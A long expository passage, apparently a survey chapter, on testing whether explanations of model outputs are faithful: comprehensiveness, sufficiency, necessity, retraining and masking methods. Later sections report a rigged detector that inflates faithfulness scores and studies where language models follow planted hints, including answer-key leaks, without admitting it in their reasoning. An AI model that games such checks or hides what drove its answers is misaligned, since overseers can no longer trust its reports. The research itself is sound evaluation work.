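normalised sufficiency = 1 − [p(x) − p(r alone)] / [p(x) − p(no text)]

Both normalised scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Take the review with more praise, where deleting "superbly acted" lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.90. If the model gives a blank review a 0.10 probability of being positive, the null difference is 0.85. Normalised sufficiency is then 0.98 and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.06, and redundancy remains the natural explanation. But if a blank review gets 0.90, the null difference is only 0.05. Normalised sufficiency falls to 0.60 and normalised comprehensiveness rises to 1, because deleting those two words has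 as much effect as deleting the entire review. In that case, comprehensiveness was low because the words could add little to a probability that was already high without them. A ratio of two such small numbers is sensitive to small changes. If the probability after deletion were 0.91, normalised comprehensiveness would drop from 1 to 0.80.

Carton and colleagues used these scores to test how well human highlights explain a model's output. They used six datasets and four kinds of model, from logistic regression to the neural language model RoBERTa. The human highlights did not reliably score well. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model, their comprehensiveness before normalising was between 0.3 and 0.5. In five of the six datasets, they were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler.

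Normalising the scores removed some of the puzzling results. Highlights in comments without attacks no longer looked sufficient. In a fact-checking dataset, highlights had seemed more comprehensive when the text refuted a claim than when it supported one, but the gap disappeared after normalising. In film reviews, however, highlights remained more comprehensive for negative reviews than for positive ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) adopted the normalised scores as a fairer basis for comparing models and tasks.

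Some sufficiency scores were low because annotators left out words that were needed. To check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, one annotator highlighted the release date but not the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. Carton and colleagues attribute other low scores to flaws in the metrics. In one example, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying down" in the next. A person can tell from these highlighted words that the sentences conflict, but their sufficiency was only 0.002 because the model had not learned that sitting and lying down are incompatible. This low score seems right as a measure of faithfulness, since the highlighted words justify the label but were not enough for this model to produce it.

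Lower confidence doesn't always mean worse answers. On a reading comprehension dataset, RoBERTa was less confident in its original answers when it saw only the sentences that people had highlighted, yet it was correct more often. This can happen because the scores measure whether the model's output stays the same, and the original output may be wrong.

### Padding, redundancy and dependence

A rationale can do well on both scores even if it contains unnecessary words, just as Ben's full list of four conditions passed both tests although any three would have been enough. To detect this padding, Carton and colleagues delete random words from the rationale, 5 per cent more at each step, and track how quickly both scores get worse.

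If sufficiency falls slowly as words are removed from the rationale, many of those words are either irrelevant or redundant. Comprehensiveness can distinguish the two, because the removed words return to the rest of the text. Irrelevant words make little difference there, but a redundant word can produce the label by itself, so comprehensiveness falls quickly. In film reviews, shorter review snippets and personal attacks, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness quickly, which suggests redundancy. In e-SNLI, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness slowly, as would happen if the highlighted words produced the label only in combination. Carton and colleagues caution that six datasets are too few to show whether the type of task explains these differences.

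Redundancy in a model also limits how high the scores can go. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with two toy models, each with four features. The first outputs 0.7 if feature 1 *or* 2 is present, plus 0.3 if feature 3 *or* 4 is present. The second needs features 1 *and* 2 for the 0.7, and 3 *and* 4 for the 0.3. With all four features present, both models output 1.

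We now delete the features one at a time, in whatever order lowers the output most. For the "or" model the best order is 1, 2, 3, 4. The total drop in output after each deletion is 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, so average comprehensiveness is 0.6. No explanation of this model can score higher, however accurate it is. For the "and" model, deleting feature 1 lowers the output by 0.7 and then deleting feature 3 lowers it by the remaining 0.3, for an average of 0.925.

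The range of possible scores also differs between real models. On short business reviews, the highest possible comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be good for the first and poor for the second. When Edin and colleagues rescaled each score between the worst and best possible values, the ranking of models often changed, but the ranking of explanation methods within one model rarely did. Raw scores are therefore much safer for comparing LIME with SHAP on one model than for comparing the faithfulness of two models' explanations.

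### Necessity and sufficiency of single words

A score for a whole rationale doesn't measure what each word in it contributed. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives every word its own necessity and sufficiency scores. In the paper's example, "I hate women", the words "hate" and "women" jointly cause the hate speech label. For a perfect classifier, "women" would be highly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but barely sufficient, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

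Balkır and colleagues replace words instead of deleting them. They blank out a random selection of words, and a language model fills each gap with up to seven words or word fragments. They trained this model only on harmless comments, because a model trained on all comments might write something hateful around the word "women". The classifier would then be right to flag the result, regardless of how it treats the word itself.

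The necessity estimate for "women" is based on how often the label changes in rewrites that replace the word, such as "I hate surprises". Some rewrites replace other words too. If a rewrite replaces three words, any of them could have caused the change, so it gets a third of the weight of a rewrite that replaces one.

To estimate sufficiency, they keep "women", replace other words, and measure how far the classifier still predicts hate speech. These rewrites get the most weight when "women" is the only original word left. For both sufficiency and necessity, they aim for about 100 rewrites per word.

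Their formal definition of sufficiency is close to PS because it starts from similar sentences that are not classed as hateful and adds the word. The estimate is more like a retention test, because it starts from the hateful sentence and assumes, without checking, that the harmless replacements neutralise the rest.

Balkır and colleagues trained two classifiers on each of three collections of comments, one to detect hate speech and one to detect abuse in general, which need not target a protected group. They then scored the words "women" and "Muslims" in plainly hateful sentences from HateCheck, a set of test sentences built from templates.

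The sufficiency scores revealed a bias against Muslims. In one of the hate speech classifiers, "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 0.81 and "women" only 0.29. It flagged 78 per cent of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims, such as "I love Muslims", but 2 per cent of those about women. A single importance score can miss this bias. "Muslims" had almost the same average SHAP value in two of the abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, but its sufficiency was 0.82 in one and 0.41 in the other. The classifier with the higher sufficiency wrongly flagged 78 per cent of the harmless sentences about Muslims, and the other flagged 22 per cent.

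Low necessity was a sign of a different error. The classifier with the lowest necessity for both words flagged 37 per cent of insults aimed at objects such as cauliflower, more than any other classifier did. The classifier with the highest necessity flagged almost no abuse aimed at targets outside the protected groups. Necessity was a weaker guide between these extremes. Two abuse classifiers had a necessity of about 0.82 for the two words, but one flagged 61 per cent of insults to individuals and the other 28 per cent.

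### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

There are many other measures of explanation quality. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures of faithfulness can rank explanations in opposite orders even without measurement error, so disagreements between measures don't always come from measuring the same thing imprecisely.

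The three measures are comprehensiveness, the sufficiency score and *infidelity*. Infidelity measures how badly importance scores predict the change in the output when the input changes. In the proof, features are removed one at a time, so infidelity is the average squared difference between each feature's importance score and the fall in the output when that feature is removed. Lower infidelity means the scores predict these changes better.

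The proof uses an invented model with four features, all present. After rescaling so that the full input has a probability of 1, removing feature 1 lowers the probability by 0.60. Removing feature 2, 3 or 4 instead lowers it by 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05. With only two features present, the probabilities are:

- features 1 and 2: 0.05
- features 2 and 3: 0.35
- features 3 and 4: 0.30
- features 1 and 4: 0.25

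Three explanations give the features different importance scores, and the two top-scoring features of each serve as its rationale:

| Importance of features 1, 2, 3, 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency score (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
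| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The explanation that picks features 1 and 2 is the best of the three by infidelity but the worst by both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Of the other two explanations, the one that picks features 2 and 3 is more sufficient, while the one that picks features 3 and 4 is more comprehensive. So any two of the three measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders.

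The first explanation has an infidelity of zero because its importance scores match the effects of removing single features. Feature 1 matters most when the other three are present, but the probability is only 0.05 when feature 2 is the only other feature kept, so features 1 and 2 are a very insufficient rationale. Deleting features 3 and 4 leaves the same probability of 0.05, which gives features 3 and 4 the highest comprehensiveness. The sufficiency score depends on the probability when only the rationale is kept, while comprehensiveness depends on how far the probability falls when the rationale is deleted.

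The model in the proof behaves sensibly, since adding a feature never lowers the probability. But a tester would probably reject all three explanations, since even the most sufficient rationale loses 0.65 of the probability when kept alone. The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not that they are common among explanations anyone would use. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a tester has to justify the choice of measure.

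### Sufficiency across other inputs

"Sufficiency" can also refer to a different test. The sufficiency score comes from a cut-down version of one input, whereas the test in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses other, unaltered inputs. Suppose a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is that it contains a zebra. The explanation is sufficient in this sense if the model labels every photograph with a zebra "savannah". The paper measures sufficiency as the share of such photographs that get the label, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice.

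Sufficiency differs from *consistency*, which covers only the inputs that receive the same explanation. A photograph that contains a zebra but receives the explanation "contains a baobab tree" would count towards the sufficiency of the explanation "contains a zebra", but not towards its consistency.

The relevant inputs for a highlighted phrase are all the other texts that contain it. A review that called a film "superbly acted but painfully dull" would count against "superbly acted" if the model labelled the review negative. The retention test would not include that review.

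The two kinds of sufficiency can also give different results for the lender. "Low income and recent default" failed the retention test. But suppose that, among applicants with both conditions, half want a large loan and, independently, half have a short credit history. The lender refuses those with at least one of these further conditions, which is three quarters of the group, so the reason's sufficiency in Dasgupta and colleagues' sense is 0.75. "Low income and large loan" scores 1 on any set of applicants, because the lender refuses everyone who has both.

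This approach avoids artificial inputs, but it needs the same explanation to apply to several inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues tested four ways of highlighting text on a simple model of film review sentiment. Estimated sufficiency was 0.71 for highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model and 0.48 for highlighting the first word of each text. Highlighting every word should have scored 1, since identical texts get identical labels. The estimate was 0 because no two texts were the same, which left nothing to compare.

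The result also depends on where people use the model. Dasgupta and colleagues remark that explanations for an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

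## Choosing what replaces the deleted content and checking the score

Most testers edit a single input instead of comparing several unaltered ones. They have to replace whatever they delete with something, and the replacement can determine whether a reason passes the test.

### Replacements and the questions they answer

Suppose Ana, whom the lender refused for a low income and a large loan, earns £18,000, and the lender counts anything under £25,000 as low. A tester who wants to know whether her low income was necessary could replace it in several ways. With invented figures, the results are:

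| Replacement for Ana's income | Result | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| A blank, which the program reads as zero | Still refused | What does the model do with an empty field? |
| The average income of all applicants, £32,000 | Approved | Would it refuse her if she had an average income? |
| The income of a random applicant | Approved in 60 per cent of draws | How often would it refuse her if her income could be anyone's? |
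| The income of a random applicant who also wants a large loan | Approved in 75 per cent of draws | How often would it refuse her if her income were typical of people with similar applications? |
| The opposite, an adequate income | Approved | Would it refuse her if this condition did not hold? |

"Low income" fails the removal test when it is replaced with a blank and passes when it is replaced with its opposite, although the model and the rest of her application are the same. The retention test can go wrong in the same way. Ben's recent default is not enough for a refusal without a short credit history. But if a tester keeps only the default and blanks everything else, the program reads his credit history as zero years, which counts as short, and refuses him.

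A tester can delete words from a text and close the gap, as DeYoung and colleagues do. Some language models have a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. Using it shows how the model behaves when the input marks a word as missing, while filling the gap with plausible words shows how it behaves on a similar text. Replacing a word with its opposite, such as "good" with "bad", is a stronger change because it removes evidence for the original label and adds evidence for the other. Testers face the same choice when they delete a sentence from a chain of thought, where they can have the model write a new one.

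*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes the replacement part of the definitions. Let f(x) be the model's output for the input x, and let S be the features in the explanation. The tester chooses a *reference distribution*, which is a source of replacement values, and calculates three averages:

- A, the average output when S stays and the tester redraws everything else
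- B, the average output when the tester redraws S and everything else stays
- C, the average output when the tester redraws everything

S is sufficient if A is close to f(x), and necessary if B is close to C. Necessity here differs from necessity in the removal test. At a branch where nine in ten applicants have a low income and want a large loan, redrawing those two conditions would leave Ana refused nine times in ten, so they would usually be unnecessary under the removal test. But the branch refuses at least nine in ten of its applicants, so B is close to C and the pair is necessary under this definition.

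### Where the sampled values come from

Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, studied how the choice of comparison cases affects explanations. They trained simple classifiers on medical records for heart disease, cervical cancer and diabetes. To estimate how sufficient a feature was for one patient's label, they took similar records with the opposite label, gave them the patient's value for that feature and counted how many switched to the patient's label. To estimate necessity, they took similar records with the patient's value and label, changed the value and counted how many switched to the opposite label.

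They then checked whether SHAP ranked the features in the same order as these estimates. SHAP also needs a set of comparison records, called the *neighbourhood*, which the researchers varied. On the heart disease data, SHAP's ranking had a correlation of 0.21 with the sufficiency ranking when all the comparison records had the patient's label, and 0.62 when they all had the opposite label. For necessity, the figures were 0.20 and 0.61. The correlation therefore depended far more on the neighbourhood than on which of the two criteria was used. LIME, which needs records with both labels, agreed best with the estimates when the neighbourhood was balanced.

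This is probably because records with the same label contain few of the values that would change the result. A tester who replaces Ana's income with the incomes of other refused applicants will often replace one low income with another. For sufficiency, some of the agreement comes from the method itself, because that estimate also starts from records with the opposite label. The study shows that the neighbourhood matters, but not which neighbourhood gives the most faithful explanation.

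### Inputs unlike anything the model has met

An edited input can be *off-distribution*, meaning unlike anything the model normally receives, and the output may then reflect the oddity of the edit. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an image classifier that classified 76.7 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New models trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed, but the original model could not use it in that form.

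Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that when the model is fixed, replacing the features clearly caused the fall. The problem they see is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but its output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on other things, such as the random numbers that training started from. In their example, a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask token makes every input the same, and the model learned nothing about that token from its training data. Every importance score then depends on the model's arbitrary response to the token.

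The problem should usually affect the retention test more, because that test deletes most of the input. If the rationale is a tenth of a film review, the retention test deletes nine tenths of the text, while the removal test deletes only one tenth.

Some replacements reduce a model's accuracy less than others. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa language models on film review sentiment and on sentence pairs, then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens in five ways. Accuracy fell least when they inserted mask tokens or set the model's attention to ignore the removed tokens. Deleting the tokens outright, as ERASER does, reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews by up to 4.7 points more than the attention method did. Replacing each token's internal representation with zeros reduced BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did.

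Averaging over plausible replacement words produces the most natural text, but it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Perhaps the new words often pointed to a different label. Accuracy would then fall because the text's meaning had changed, even if the text was not unusual input for the model.

*From Plausible to Actionable* warns that unnatural text can cause a large language model to refuse to answer, and that the model may rely more on what it learned in training than on the input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) deletes whole sentences from a prompt and checks whether the new output still supports the original statement. Removal had a limited effect for every explanation method tested, because the model could write plausible text from memory. The model's memory is a redundant cause that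 the tester cannot delete, so a faithful explanation can fail the removal test.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replace the top-ranked share with the average colour, and train new models from scratch. If the ranking is good, the new models should be much less accurate.

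One test of retraining used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The features were deliberately ranked in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

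ROAR takes a lot of computing time. For three collections of images, Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each. ROAR also judges a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot test the reason given in one refusal letter.

A more basic problem is that retraining tests a different model. Suppose the lender retrains its model without incomes, and the new model learns to use postcodes to guess who has a low income. It may still refuse Ana, but that would not show that the original model ignored her income. ROAR tests whether other features could make up for the missing ones after retraining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ, but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed features mattered to the original. If accuracy stays the same, the removed features may have been uninformative or redundant. Shanklin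 and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework because it changes the model itself.

ROAR scores can also improve when an importance map has gained no information about how the model works. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered importance maps without using the model or the data, so the changes could not add such information, yet the scores often improved. They trace this to a bias in favour of blurry maps.

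### Training on masked inputs

The model can instead learn to handle missing words during training. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with the same label but a random 50 to 95 per cent of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing tokens. The differences between replacement methods almost disappeared.

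*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports no loss of accuracy from a similar method, even though the models learned to treat fully masked texts as normal inputs. However, training took about twice as many passes through the data and was unstable on two tasks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes such training part of its definition of faithfulness. Importance scores must predict the effects of edits, and the model must have been trained on that kind of edit.

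This remedy is of little use to an auditor who receives a finished model. Unlike ROAR, it allows tests of individual explanations, but the results apply to the lender's decisions only if the lender uses the specially trained model.

The training can also change the scores considerably. Hase and colleagues tried many random rationales for each text and kept the best-scoring one. The average scores were:

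| Type of text | Sufficiency score (low is good): ordinary training | With masked copies | Comprehensiveness (high is good): ordinary training | With masked copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | −0.02 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Yes-or-no questions | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Clinical trials | −0.17 | −0.13 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Factual claims | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Reading comprehension | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

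Hase and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a group of words that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. But the training may also have changed what the model relies on. Because the shortened copies keep their labels, the model learns to reach the right label from whatever words remain. That would make more words redundant, so comprehensiveness would fall even if the explanations were just as faithful.

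Comprehensiveness fell for all five types of text, but sufficiency changed much only for sentence pairs, even though the sufficiency test removes more of the input and so should be affected more by unfamiliar inputs. The share of the input that a test removes is therefore a poor guide to how much its score will change.

### Partial masking

A gentler edit removes only part of each word. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, and *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* sets some of these to zero at random, with the share depending on the word's importance. A word with an importance of 0.8 loses about 80 per cent of its numbers in the removal test and keeps about 80 per cent in the retention test. The model never receives a text with most words completely missing, and the tester does not have to decide how many words belong in the rationale.

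The method requires access to the model's internal representations and an importance score for every word, so it cannot test a bare list of reasons. A half-erased word may also be unlike the inputs the model was trained on. The formulas give perfect scores to any explanation that assigns every word an importance of 1, because the retention test then keeps the entire text and the removal test erases it. To prevent this, the tester would have to limit the total importance assigned across the words.

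### Checking scores against random explanations

Checking whether a score measures faithfulness is hard because, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, there is no known correct explanation to compare against without knowledge of the model's internal reasoning. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, use random explanations instead. They pair an explanation from a method such as LIME with random importance scores for the same text, and calculate how often a measure scores the first above the second. They call this share the measure's *diagnosticity*, which would be 50 per cent if the measure scored explanations at random.

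Chan and colleagues made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two kinds of model. Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency score had the highest average diagnosticity of the six measures, between 73 and 77 per cent. The worst measure recorded only whether deleting the top-ranked word changed the label. Its diagnosticity was about 8 per cent for BERT, because deleting one word rarely changes the label and a tie counts as a failure.

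The check assumes that explanations from established methods are more faithful than random ones, which may be false. When Hooker and colleagues tested popular methods on images with ROAR, many did no better than random rankings. Even a measure that passes the check may not distinguish a good explanation from a mediocre one.

Random selections are also useful as a baseline for individual results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* matches the number of random tokens to the average number that the explanations use. Otherwise, a random selection could do well on the retention test just by keeping more of the text.

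### Models with a planted reason

A stricter check uses a model whose reason the tester already knows. Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, with its four informative features, is a simple case. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this for language models by planting false facts. One version of a model learns that Rihanna is a researcher, and another learns that she is a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is therefore a faithful explanation of the first model's answer but not of the second's. For the first model, a good measure should score "she is a researcher" higher than "she is a lawyer".

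Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures for written explanations on four tasks and two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. They did not test comprehensiveness or the sufficiency score. No measure was significantly better than guessing (0.50) on every task with both models. The most reliable measure, which rewords the model's reasoning, scored above 0.50 in all eight combinations of task and model, but three of those results could be due to chance. Another measure, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 0.82 on fact-checking with one model and 0.28 with the other. Results did not clearly improve with models of up to 72 billion parameters.

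Measuring the change in the model's confidence worked much better than recording only whether the answer changed. The measure that scored 0.82 using confidence scored 0.008 in its yes-or-no form. Some of the other poor results may have occurred because the false facts were not planted successfully. In the analogy task, the supposedly faithful explanation was the more natural one for the models in fewer than half of the pairs, which suggests that the planting often failed.

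### Raising the score without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues asked whether a model could get better scores while its explanations stayed the same. They added a detector that identifies whether a text is complete, consists only of the rationale, or has had the rationale deleted. The original model handles complete texts as usual. The modified model outputs full confidence in the label when it receives only the rationale, and zero confidence when the rationale has been deleted.

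On film reviews, comprehensiveness for explanations based on attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. For words highlighted at random, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the trick. The model's accuracy on complete reviews did not change. The trick works because shortened texts look so different from complete ones that a program can treat them differently.

Hsia and colleagues also found a way to game EVAL-X, a method meant to avoid off-distribution inputs. EVAL-X trains a second model on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can predict the correct label from the rationale alone. To game it, they took the original model's prediction and highlighted the words in the text most typical of that label in the training data. With ten such words, the second model was right 83.7 per cent of the time, close enough to the original model's 92.5 per cent to pass. But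 those words would have been the same for any model that made the same prediction, so they are no evidence of how this model reached it.

Even without cheating, a developer who chooses the model or explanation method with the best score could favour unusual behaviour on shortened texts over better explanations. The risk is smaller for an auditor who tests a model that nobody has tuned to the score.

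### Whether either test is more reliable

Neither test is clearly more reliable. Chan and colleagues found a small advantage for comprehensiveness with BERT, at 76.7 per cent against 73.6 per cent for sufficiency. They suggest this is because BERT interprets each word in light of all the others, so deleting important words disturbs the whole text. With a simpler neural network that lacks this property, the figures were 75.5 and 75.1 per cent.

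*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* also reports higher average diagnosticity for comprehensiveness than for sufficiency, but its figures are much lower, at 0.394 and 0.349, both worse than guessing. Partial masking raised them to 0.529 and 0.462. Chan and colleagues used two of the same datasets, so differences in data cannot explain the whole gap. One possible reason is that the paper's formulas count any rise in probability as zero, which creates ties. Because the result depends so much on the details of the calculation, it is weak evidence that removal is the better test.

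Comprehensiveness is also easier to inflate than sufficiency. With Hsia and colleagues' detector, comprehensiveness rose by an average of 0.59 on film reviews, while sufficiency improved by only 0.05. The model was already confident when it saw only the rationale, so sufficiency had little room to improve. On yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness rose by 0.63 and sufficiency improved by 0.20.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness on two models when it was already known which should be more faithful. Its sufficiency measure ranked the models correctly. One necessity measure, which blocks the model's attention to parts of the text, ranked them in the wrong order, with a difference too large to be chance. Another necessity measure, which estimates the effect of very small changes without removing anything, ranked them correctly. The fault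 may therefore lie in how the tester removes the reason, not in necessity as a criterion.

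## Testing the factors a language model names and those it omits

When a language model explains its own output, it usually names a few factors instead of scoring every word. A tester can remove or keep each factor, as they would a highlighted phrase. But the list may leave out something that mattered, and testing only the listed factors will not reveal the omission.

### Naming the top three factors

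Pawar and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in two tasks. In 100 made-up cases, a model read a client profile with 18 features and chose one of 13 financial advisors. In another 100, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt or a request for illegal advice. The model then ranked the three features, or the three kinds of risk, that it said had most influenced its decision. The study tested three Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, which it counted as eight models.

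To estimate how necessary a client feature was, the researchers replaced its value with the most different valid one, such as the oldest age band for the youngest, and ran the model three times. If the model chose a different advisor in two of the three runs, the feature scored 0.67. For a prompt, they deleted one risky passage and counted any change in the rating, even of one point. To estimate sufficiency, they kept one client feature, marked the other 17 as unknown, and recorded how often the model still chose the same advisor. For a prompt, they kept only the ordinary request and one risky passage. They call the two estimates PN and PS, but their PS measures whether the original outcome persists, while Tian and Pearl's starts from cases with a different outcome.

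The averages over the eight models were:

| | Advisors: PN | Advisors: PS | Prompts: PN | Prompts: PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the model's stated order | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |
| Responses in which an unnamed factor outscored a named one | 57.6% | 58.1% | 25.8% | 8.9% |

A correlation of 1 means that the measured order of the three factors matches the stated order. Swapping two neighbours in the list gives 0.5, and reversing the list gives −1. An average of 0.35 is therefore worse than if every response had swapped two neighbours. Models varied widely. On the prompts, the correlation with PN was 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.014 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

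In more than half of the advisor responses, at least one feature the model had not named scored higher than one it had named. The models still did far better than chance, since three features picked at random would be the top three only once in 816 tries if all 18 scores were different. But some of the omitted features mattered a lot. The highest-scoring unnamed feature had an average PN of 0.698, close to the 0.731 of the feature named first and well above the 0.482 of the one named third. Chance inflates this average somewhat, because it uses the highest of 15 scores and each score comes from only three runs.

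The rates are lower for prompts partly because there are fewer candidates. If a prompt has four risky passages and the model names three, only one is left unnamed. Single passages were also rarely sufficient. The risk named third had an average PS of only 0.042, so many comparisons were probably between two zeros, and a tie doesn't count as an omission.

The kinds of risk that models named most often were not always the most influential. Harmful requests had the highest PN and PS, followed by requests for illegal advice, but the models named jailbreak attempts more often than either. Someone monitoring the system by counting stated reasons would misjudge which risks most influenced the ratings.

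More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name but not how to rank them. Measured by PS, it left out a stronger feature in 76 per cent of advisor responses with reasoning off and in 40 per cent at the highest setting. The correlations between the stated and measured orders went up and down between settings.

### Two orders for the same factors

Part of the disagreement comes from how Pawar and colleagues posed the question. They told the models to consider both whether changing a feature would change the outcome and whether the feature alone would determine it, but asked for only one ranking. The correlation between necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) was only 0.18 to 0.35 for advisors, so a model that ranked its three features perfectly by necessity would have done badly on sufficiency.

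Joint and redundant causes could both produce such differences. Suppose a client's age rules out most advisors, but the choice among the rest depends on the client's goals. Changing the age would change the recommendation, yet the age alone would not be enough to produce it. Now suppose that the client's net worth and investible assets both support recommending the same advisor. Either might be enough alone, but changing one would make no difference if the other stayed the same. A reader who sees "age, net worth, goals" can't tell whether the factors listed are joint or redundant causes.

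Testing factors one at a time can also miss them. Each of the four conditions behind Ben's refusal fails both tests on its own, so all four would score zero on both PN and PS. Pawar and colleagues leave responses with tied scores out of their correlations, so a case like Ben's would drop out of the results. They also average the single-feature PNs of the three named features and of the three strongest unnamed ones, and get 0.584 and 0.561, but they don't test what happens when three features change together.

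The scores also depend on the edit. On two of the models, the researchers compared substituting the opposite value with marking the value as unknown:

| Position in the model's list | Average PN, opposite value | Average PN, blank |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.615 | 0.531 |
| Second | 0.438 | 0.335 |
| Third | 0.322 | 0.254 |

The order is the same with both edits, which suggests that blanks did not cause the downward pattern. However, a much weaker edit can erase the pattern. When the researchers replaced a risky passage with another of the same kind, such as one insult for another, average PN for the first-named risk was 0.311, compared with 0.706 when they used a passage of a contrasting kind. With same-kind replacements, the second and third risks scored about the same as the first. This is expected if the model responds to the kind of risk and not to the exact words, but it means that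 readers can learn little from a PN of 0.3 or 0.7 without a description of the edit.

The models also had to choose from a fixed list of factor names. When they could use their own words, the text in a given position of their answer list changed in 93 per cent of repeats for advisors and 86 per cent for prompts. With fixed names, it changed in 24 per cent for both. Much of that difference is rewording. Fixed names make the test possible, but chatbot users normally see free text, and someone has to match each phrase to a part of the input. The clients and prompts were synthetic, so the figures may not hold for real ones.

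*From Plausible to Actionable* objects more generally that tests based on altered inputs do not suit a model's explanations of itself. Pawar and colleagues partly avoid this objection by treating an explanation as a set of predictions about the model's behaviour and making no claims about its internal reasoning.

### Hints that change the answer

An explanation can go wrong by naming a factor that had no influence or by omitting one that did. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts both as errors, because it defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions a factor if and only if the factor influences the decision. In practice, it treats a factor as influential only if adding it changes the outcome. By that standard, Ben's letter would be unfaithful if it mentioned his low income and large loan, because his application already fails on other grounds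 and adding them does not change the outcome.

Hint tests avoid this difficulty by using only cases in which the added factor changed the answer. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint was necessary for that answer. The tester then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

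*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that suggested answers and similar biases swayed models without appearing in their explanations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

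Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights, and got 10,276 answers that switched to the hinted option. The share of these answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, for hints that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, and highest, at 79.4 per cent, for hints that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Model size made little difference.

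These rates depend on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the two studies may have counted different things as an acknowledgement. The rate also depends on the judge. On the same transcripts, Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3 per cent when a Claude model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and 98.9 per cent under a second procedure that accepted any text matching certain keywords and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models.

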